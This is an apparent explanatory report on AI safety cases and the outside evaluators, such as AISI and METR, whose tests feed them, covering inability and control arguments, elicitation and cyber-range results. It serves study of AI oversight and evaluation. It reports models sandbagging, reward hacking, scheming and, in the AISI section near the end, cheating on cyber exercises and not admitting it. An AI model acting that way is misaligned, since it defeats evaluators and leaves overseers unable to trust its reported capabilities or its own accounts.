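# Independent AI evaluators and the evidence they supply for safety cases

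## Safety cases and the bodies that test AI from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have recently taken up the idea. Some of the evidence can come from independent evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test a system or review the developer's safety reasoning. The best known include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Singapore's AI Verify, and two private research organisations, METR and Apollo Research.

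### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a type of assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. That property might be security or reliability, but in a safety case it is an acceptably low level of risk. ISO/IEC (2011), an international standard since replaced by a 2022 edition, listed the contents of an assurance case as a top-level claim about a property of the system, systematic argumentation about that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions underlying the argument. AISI takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to show safety for one particular use in "a given environment".

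The phrase "given environment" matters because a good safety case for a model that customers reach through a monitored online service may be worthless for the same model released as a file that anyone can download, and vice versa.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides the content into claim, argument and evidence. The claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is the results or records it relies on, and the argument is the explanation of why that evidence supports that claim. An invented example for a chat assistant, cut down to three lines:

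- Claim: this model, offered through a monitored online service, does not give a novice significant help towards making a biological weapon.
- Argument: a novice would need help with laboratory steps that textbooks leave out, and a model that cannot guide anyone through those steps, even when testers work hard to draw out its best performance, cannot give that help.
- Evidence: the model's scores on questions about failed laboratory procedures, the scores of human experts on the same questions, and a record of how the testers prompted the model.

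(This is an inability argument: the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries or is asked.)

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects a safety case's claim to its evidence. Without it, readers must guess how the test scores support the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this gap in a published framework for AI safety cases. The framework placed evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

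Real safety cases are much longer than three lines. Each claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those on its own evidence, forming a tree. Rushby calls the reasoning inductive because good evidence strongly supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. He adds that there is no generally accepted method for measuring how strong that support is. Evaluating a safety case is therefore a matter of judgement, so it matters who evaluates it.

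### From reactors to language models

British nuclear engineers began to write safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made the practice compulsory in 1965. Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and according to Rushby, reportable accidents there fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the safety cases caused.

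Early safety cases were long prose accounts of a design and the reasons for it. Engineers added explicit arguments later because of computers. In the late 1970s, the UK considered buying an American reactor design in which computers ran some functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the British safety case realised they had no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they required an argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

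Aviation regulators take a somewhat different approach. For airliner software, they accept guidelines called DO-178C, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. An earlier edition already required people independent of the development team to carry out some of the checks. Rushby thinks the historical record vindicates the guidelines, since no one has traced a serious airliner incident to software that was faulty by their definition. But a checklist drawn from experience works only to the extent that the new system resembles the old ones. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, lists the assurance case as one way to justify a method that the guidelines do not cover.

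*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions such as a release. A large part of the reasoning is that frontier AI is an extreme example of a system with few precedents. The paper argues that experts cannot yet say which precautions will reduce the risk enough, so a regulator that writes detailed rules may lock in bad ones. The companies hold most of the expertise and information, and there are few enough of them that reviewing each case individually is feasible. The proposal also moves the burden of proof to the developer, since a reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

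Several developers already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger protections are needed, such as the ability to help substantially with a chemical or biological weapon. Under Buhl and colleagues' proposal, a developer would have to show that its new model stays below its own thresholds and also explain why a model below them is safe enough.

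Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for an AI system. Its invented target is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. The evidence includes the developer's own evaluation report and a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The developer must prepare a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, such as a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools. Deriving such a low probability from test scores would be very difficult. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that use them, although most practitioners believe they do.

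AISI started a research programme on the idea in the same year. It reasoned that 2024 models lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests could be enough to support a safety case. More capable models might need other kinds of argument, and AISI wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for systems significantly more advanced than those available at the time.

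Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI safety cases have lost part of the original method. Aerospace engineers, they point out, base the claim that an engine is safe on design decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many. The AI safety cases they reviewed mostly begin once the model exists, and argue that the developer looked for problems and found none serious enough to stop the release. The danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

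That criticism applies with some force to outside evaluation. An evaluator who receives a nearly finished model can find out a good deal about what it does, but can say very little about how the company chose its training methods or which hazards it considered a year earlier unless the company also opens its records.

### Why a developer's own tests may not convince

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker (a board or a regulator) acts on it. The developer's wish to release its product could bias the case. Even an entirely honest developer can be subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a conclusion one already holds, which Rushby identifies as a basic hazard in judging any assurance case. People who have spent months arguing that their system is safe are badly placed to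 find flaws in their own argument.

A difficulty specific to AI testing is that a model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills either because it lacks them or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a low score means little to a reader who cannot tell how much of that effort was made. A developer that wants a low score can get one by stopping elicitation early, without falsifying anything.

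The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's existing work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. The assessor may instead examine the design of the tests, for example whether a puzzle-style hacking exercise measures the skills a real attacker needs. Or the assessor may check all the reasoning from evidence to conclusion for common mistakes, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often struggle to get. Reviewing documents shows how the company designed its safeguards, which may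 not be how they run.

Robustness means that the assessor tests the developer's claims with different methods of its own choosing. The Forum's examples are METR's task suites for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to break through a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. If separate groups reach similar conclusions by different methods, those conclusions deserve more confidence. The Forum concedes, however, that outside methods vary in quality, that few people have all the necessary skills, and that users may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

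Supplementation means adding capacity. For example, a company with too few biosecurity specialists might bring some in to design a test. This can greatly improve the evidence, but it is a weak check on the company because the specialists are there to help produce its assessment rather than challenge it.

The distinction is useful when reading a safety case. Re-running a test checks the evidence line of the three-line example above, while reviewing the test's design checks the argument line. An independent test can challenge the claim directly, by getting the model to do what the developer said it could not do. So when a developer writes that external experts took part in testing, it matters which of these things the experts did. The scheme comes from the Forum, which represents the companies under assessment. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the companies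 to decide when that is.

Before release, outside evaluators test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a given point in training. If the developer continues training afterwards, the released model will differ slightly from the one the evaluator tested, and somebody has to argue that the difference does not matter. The findings may appear in the evaluator's own publication or in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. Some developers also write a risk report, a document arguing how large the risks from their models are. The risk report is the closest of these documents to a safety case because it contains an argument as well as results.

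### The five bodies

According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 but kept the abbreviation AISI. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would take over the institute as the government divided up that department's work.

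Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that, under an executive order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

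METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation under its present name in 2023. Apollo Research also started in 2023. AI Verify differs from the others because its main products are tools that companies use to test their own AI applications.

| Body | Legal status | Founding and names | Money | What it tests | What it hands over |
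|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research organisation inside the UK government | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; present name since February 2025 | UK government, £66 million a year | Cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy, human influence and other risks of frontier models | Findings to developers and governments; public reports; open-source test software |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; CAISSI since autumn 2026) | Part of NIST, in the US Commerce Department | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute; renamed in 2025 and 2026 | US government, $10 million a year | Frontier models and their safeguards | Guidance for developers; evaluation reports, which it had stopped publishing by August 2026 |
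| AI Verify (Singapore) | Not-for-profit foundation set up by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Testing framework 2022; foundation 2023 | Singapore government, through that agency | AI applications, against governance principles such as fairness and robustness | Open-source test tools and accounts of trial projects |
| METR | US nonprofit | Began as ARC Evals; separate since 2023 | Donations | How far models can carry out long tasks and AI research on their own | Measurements, evaluation reports and reviews of developers' risk reports |
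| Apollo Research | Private organisation; began as a sponsored project of a charity, Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Philanthropic grants at the start | Scheming and related deception | Findings to developers, often for the system card; research papers |

The British budget is AISI's own figure. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, although most of the leading developers are American companies. Who pays the private bodies, and whether the payment compromises their work, is also disputed.

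None of the five certifies a frontier model as safe. Before a new type of airliner enters service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration agrees with the manufacturer on which regulations apply, the manufacturer proposes how it will show that it has met them, and the agency grants or refuses a certificate. Outside evaluators of AI have no comparable set of requirements to test against. The Frontier Model Forum describes standards for accrediting assessors as being at an early stage, and says that different assessors' results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for capability tests. An evaluator can report what it tried on a particular checkpoint, with the access and time it had, and what happened. The developer decides in its own safety case whether that is enough to justify a release.

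## How a test result supports a claim in a safety case

An outside evaluator usually reports a test result, such as the share of hacking exercises that a model solved. The developer needs to support a much broader claim, such as that criminals could not use the model to attack a power station. Several steps of reasoning connect the two, and the result supports the claim only if every step holds.

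Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote out these steps for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is too weak to raise cyber risk unacceptably. The model is hypothetical, so the template contains no results.

### From the claim down to the score

Goemans and colleagues start from the top claim and break it into narrower ones until they reach a claim that test results can support directly. One branch of their tree, simplified, has five levels:

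1. Deploying this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. The system cannot bring the non-expert up to an apprentice's score on two sets of hacking exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
4. It cannot do so in any of the settings in which the testers ran the exercises.
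5. The recorded scores are all below the apprentice's.

To get from level 1 to level 2, the developer lists the ways harm could occur, called risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. An attacker who is a technical non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, while an apprentice has worked in cybersecurity for one to three years. The developer can concentrate on the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder attacks. The top claim has no number, unlike the target of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used for illustration. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists.

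Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so at level 3 they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises where success should correlate with success in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Software can grade these exercises. To set the pass mark, the testers need to know how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises without the AI.

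Level 4 exists because there are several ways to run the exercises. In a human uplift experiment, researchers measure how much better people do with the AI than without it. This addresses the question about non-experts most directly, but these experiments are expensive and the volunteers may be less determined than real criminals. In an automated test, the model works alone as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools. The developer needs automated tests too, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is better at hacking than the attacker is.

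Outside evidence can enter at almost every level. Goemans and colleagues suggest having authoritative third parties supply or check the risk models, partly because some attack methods are secret and a national cybersecurity authority may know of dangers that a developer does not. They also suggest having outsiders validate the exercises, since a developer eager to release its product has a reason to choose exercises that the model does badly on. Independent reviewers can also look for mistakes in how the developer ran the tests and interpreted the results. An evaluator that runs its own tests, as AISI and METR do, adds new scores at the bottom of the tree. The developer still writes the four levels of reasoning that connect those scores to the claim about risk.

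### Four claims behind a low score

A low score counts against a dangerous capability only if four other claims are true:

- the exercises cover the risk;
- the testers drew out the model's best performance;
- the model did not sandbag, meaning that it did not deliberately underperform;
- the checkpoint that the testers used matches the model that the developer deploys.

Poor coverage is easy to miss because the results themselves can be sound. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do that, and that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the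 argument from outside. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on the kinds of task in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the same abilities in deployment.

The reviewers also criticized the theory that connects those abilities to harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. A model with access to a similar update system might do severe damage even if it failed every stealth test. The review was limited because DeepMind did little more than clarify its top claim and receive a draft for comment, and because the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

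The effort testers must put into elicitation depends on the attacker they have in mind. A modest effort may be enough to imitate a novice. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want the best methods available, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Ideally, testers stop only when they expect no known method to bring a large improvement. An independent reviewer should then read the testers' report and transcripts of individual runs.

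*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the gold standard for testing whether a model has an ability, because a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks it. But fine-tuning can miss an ability if there are too few demonstrations, or if the model would succeed by a different method from the one demonstrated. A hostile state might also have better training material than the testers, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities.

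Fine-tuning also gives some protection against sandbagging, since training a model on correct answers can bring out an ability it was hiding. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, and treated it as a hypothetical failure. Evaluators such as Apollo Research now test for it directly.

The template has no separate place to show that the checkpoint matches the deployed model. The nearest equivalent is in Clymer and colleagues, who want the developer to show that the system will stay incapable even as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment. They suggest that the developer keep testing after release, but this works badly for a model whose weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy) are free to download, since the developer cannot take the copies back.

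A deployed system may also have long-term memory or extra tools that the tested model lacked, and these may let it do things it could not do in the test. Barrett and colleagues complained that DeepMind had not made clear whether its safety case covered the bare language model or the model with such additions.

### Two calculations

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 independent attempts at a set of dangerous tasks, and the model fails every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, then the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

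p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The evaluator can report a 95% upper bound of about 4.9% on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, a test run would show no successes less than one time in twenty.

At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who could try 50 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The attempts must also be independent. If the 60 attempts were six tries at each of ten tasks, and the model always fared the same on all six, the evaluator would have only ten separate observations, and the bound would rise to about 26%.

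The bound also applies only to those tasks under those test conditions, however many attempts are run. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a score on a standard set of questions predicts the score on other questions from the same set, but real attackers do not choose their tasks from that set.

Another calculation, with hypothetical inputs, shows why elicitation matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A model without the capability fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time, because the testers are good at drawing it out. Among 1,000 such models, 800 lack the capability, and 760 of those fail. The other 200 have it, and 10 of those fail. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the capability is therefore 10 in 770, or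 1.3%.

Now suppose that weak elicitation or sandbagging raises the chance that a dangerous model fails the test from 0.05 to 0.4. The same 760 safe models fail, but so do 80 dangerous ones, so the chance that a model that failed is dangerous is 80 in 840, or 9.5%. The published score is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only "the model failed" cannot tell whether the chance that it is dangerous is about one in 77 or about one in ten.

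The calculation is easy, but good inputs are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning in their review of DeepMind's case, asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They reported verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers. They thought the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent, and the main disagreements were about whether the tasks resembled deployment at all. They also said the exercise made them look harder at the evidence, although its outputs were not directly useful. The 1.3% and the 9.5% seem best treated the same way, as a guide to which assumption deserves the most scrutiny and not as figures to copy into a real safety case.

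### What makes a test of an agent valid

When models work as agents, the way an evaluator sets up a test can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers a developer's advice on test setup and focuses mainly on the harness, which is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, including prompts, tools, memory and the software that retries failed steps. For example, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available to the model, so a test with a simpler harness would have understated the model's ability.

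The right harness depends on the claim. For claims about what a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. To compare several models, an evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, it should build the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount. An evaluator that runs ten models in one standard harness may therefore rank them fairly but understate what each can do, so a developer can't use the low scores to support an inability argument.

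A test result also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When AISI tested models on a simulated computer network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI thinks evaluators should describe a result like this as a lower bound on the model's capability. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

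OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a score. Some raise it and others lower it, which matters for an inability argument because only an artificially low score makes a dangerous model look safe.

| Hazard | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring | Too high |
| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training, or finds them during the test | Too high |
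| Refusal | The model declines the task, so its ability stays hidden | Too low |
| Broken tasks | Files are missing, or the scoring rejects correct answers | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |

Inflated test scores make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

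OpenAI wants every report to state the claim under test, the exact system (model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards), the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for these hazards. That would let a reader judge most of the supporting claims behind a low score. The developer would still have to show separately that the deployed system is the same as the tested one. The playbook also does not cover how to test whether a model is misaligned. Its advice mostly raises measured capability, which is the cautious direction for a safety case, although it also suits a company that sells capable models.

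### Whether a test can show that an ability is missing

Success on a test shows that a model can do the task, but after a failure, better prompting or scaffolding might still have produced a success. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore conclude that tests can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With new scaffolding from a later project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Citing the original 5% as evidence that the model lacked this ability would have been badly wrong.

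Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. An evaluator only has to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. The evaluator might be better at this than most attackers, especially with a version of the model that has no safety training. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers can steal or download the weights, and they may never have had it over a hostile state. Barnett and Thiergart also think that evaluators in 2024 were falling well short of the necessary effort. They see no equivalent exception for a misaligned model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

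Their argument is logically correct, but they go further and deny that a failed test is strong evidence that an ability is missing. In the calculation above, a failed test is quite strong evidence if the 0.05 is correct, and much weaker evidence if the true figure is 0.4. They point out that evaluators have no principled way to find out which figure applies.

Clymer and colleagues answer this difficulty with a margin of safety. If a model fails both the dangerous task and much easier versions of it, the conclusion holds even if the testers missed much of what the model can do. Nobody worries, for example, that better scaffolding would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, capable of causing a catastrophe. The Naptime result suggests that developers should measure the margin in task difficulty, because a gap of many percentage points on one benchmark can disappear suddenly.

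AISI takes a similar position on the template that its own staff helped to write. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, it calls the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence should fall as test results approach a threshold. At that point, small doubts start to matter: whether the tasks represent the real risk, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

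In the illustrative example, suppose the model's predecessor came close to the threshold, so the starting chance of a dangerous capability is 50% instead of 20%. If a test with strong elicitation finds no dangerous capability, there is still a 5% chance that the model has one. With weak elicitation or sandbagging, that chance is about 30%. So a developer needs the best elicitation when the commercial cost of finding a dangerous capability is highest.

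### When a model is too capable for this argument

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring or limited access to the internet.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
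- **Deference:** AI advisers, which people have good reason to trust, judge that the system is safe.

They expect developers to rely on these in roughly this order as models improve. They rate tests of dangerous capability as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, for instance, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues warned that the methods for the other three were not yet established.

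Capability tests remain useful when a developer moves on to control. A control argument has much the same structure as a capability argument, except that the red team attacks the system with its restrictions in place, and the developer has to show that neither users nor the model can get round them. AISI expects safety cases to include the failure of a well-motivated red team as evidence. This evidence has the same weakness as a low test score, because a better team might have succeeded. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes this point about models that might manipulate people. Once a model's skills are comparable to those of human experts, it becomes hard to justify assuming that the red team's best attack is at least as good as the model's.

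A safeguard that stops criminals from misusing a model does not rule out harm the model might cause by itself. AISI therefore expects that arguments based on such safeguards will usually also include an inability claim, namely that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object to this whole line of work from the standpoint of established safety engineering. They found an argument missing from the cyber template. Under its claim about novel cyberattacks, which are unlike any seen before, the template puts a monitoring plan, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

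The mistake in the diagram also affects the argument, because monitoring might show that the developer would notice a novel attack, but it cannot show that the model is unable to help with one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an attack could do its damage before anyone reacted, that monitoring may miss harm from openly released models, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut a model down.

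AI researchers recommend safety cases because they have a record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues make the broader objection that this record does not support the recommendation if researchers adopt the name without the methods. For example, they criticise Clymer and colleagues for proposing that reviewers read a "risk case" (an argument that the system is dangerous) alongside the safety case. Engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. This criticism seems weaker than the one about missing arguments, since a method that failed to replace safety cases could still be useful as a check on them.

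Their alternative starts from hazards and follows each one through the life of the system. If the hazard is that a model could help someone with chemical or biological weapons, the developer would first record that this ability comes from material in the training data, and that not all of that material can be removed. The developer would then train the model to refuse, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and name someone who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. The safety case would depend less on test scores, so a misleading score would do less damage.

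In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had already said that they did not think a complete safety case for a frontier model was feasible at the time, and they offered their template as a building block for one. AISI had also written that year that a full case would need to cover the company's safety culture and staff training. These concessions address the criticism that the template is incomplete, but not the criticism that the evidence comes almost entirely from the end of development.

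Barrett and colleagues, one of whom is a long-standing specialist in assurance cases, reached a similar view after working through DeepMind's argument. They judge that tests of a model's behaviour cannot on their own provide the assurance needed to deploy a system that could cause severe harm. They point out that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never accept product testing without evidence about the process and the organisation as well.

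## UK AI Security Institute: capability and safeguard tests

According to an opinion piece from the think tank CEPA, AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It has no legal power to demand models, but under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft share theirs with it before release. AISI cannot count on this access. In September 2026, it wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The next month, however, a minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

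### Choosing and running the tests

After about a year of work, AISI described its methods in a post titled *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It chooses to test models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. AISI concedes that this could miss other dangerous models. Ideally, it would also retest a model whenever the developer adds a tool such as web search or someone finds a better method of elicitation.

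AISI chooses risks by how much harm they could do and by whether a government can contribute something, such as secret knowledge of how attackers work. In its first year, the areas it chose were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on people and society, models acting autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. AISI builds risk models for these areas and wants eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a capability threshold.

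AISI asks developers for more access than customers get, because a model's refusals keep testers from seeing what it can do. It asks for a helpful-only version, which does not refuse harmful instructions, and for the ability to fine-tune the model and switch its safeguards on and off. It also wants the developer's own test results for comparison.

AISI has five main ways of testing:

| Method | What AISI does | Main weakness |
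|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Asks the model for instructions or troubleshooting in a risky field; a second language model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme | Unlike real use |
| Agent tasks | Gives the model software tools and a task with many steps, often a capture-the-flag exercise | Often tests one skill at a time |
| Expert red-teaming | Has specialists probe the model by hand, following a set scenario or pursuing a broad goal | Covers few areas, and usually tries each scenario once |
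| Human uplift studies | Compares people using the AI with people using existing tools such as internet search | Slow and hard to design |
| Simulated networks | Puts an agent inside an imitation of a company's computer network and tells it to take control | Simpler than real networks |

Question sets take fewer resources than uplift studies but depend on them for interpretation. An uplift study can show what level of ability is worrying, and AISI can then use question sets to track how close each new model comes to that level. AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

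In *Early lessons*, AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If they turn up something surprising or worrying, AISI spends another week or two on tailored elicitation and some red-teaming. If there is a large jump in capability, AISI does several weeks of full red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study.

This is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but it suits inability arguments badly because models that look weak in the first tier get the least elicitation. A developer who wants to argue inability needs strong elicitation for those models. AISI calls it an open question how often the light tests miss something the heavier ones would catch.

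Testing before a release is usually rushed, so AISI prepares as much as it can before the model arrives. It writes down the method, the scoring rules and a draft report with the kinds of headline it expects, and its research directors and outside advisers comment on all three. This practice, called preregistration, also makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. AISI leaves the final prompts open because it has to tune them to each model. It tunes them on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the score.

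AISI reports its results to the developer and to government, and publishes some of them. It has never presented them as a verdict that a model is safe. It wrote that an evaluation is a "snapshot" of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and that the science is "too nascent" for outside tests to serve as certification. That position had changed little by October 2026, when AISI offered help with technical standards in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) but did not seek to impose requirements on developers.

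AISI also compares models with each other and over time, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in separate studies. In one comparison of cyber skills, AISI found that the leading open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag exercises test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across several machines. To test the whole sequence, AISI built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The full attack requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

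In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a cyber range, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished three of them and was the first to finish the range. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps makes the range more informative than a pass or fail test, because it also measures how close a model comes when it doesn't finish.

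The next month, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better than the earlier one. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time.

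The difference between three and six successes hardly matters for an inability argument, since a single success refutes the claim that the model cannot take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has access. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. CEPA's author wrote that AISI had warned of a model that could hack "previously secure critical infrastructure", which goes well beyond this result.

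AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, tested attacks on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned against reading much into the failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part. The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower as well. A developer who cited the April failure as evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial systems would have had to withdraw that evidence about a month later.

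A model's successes also need checking, because it may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber exercises and found it in all five (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models did not admit it when questioned, so asking the model is a poor substitute for the sort of human review that halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

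### Zero Energy

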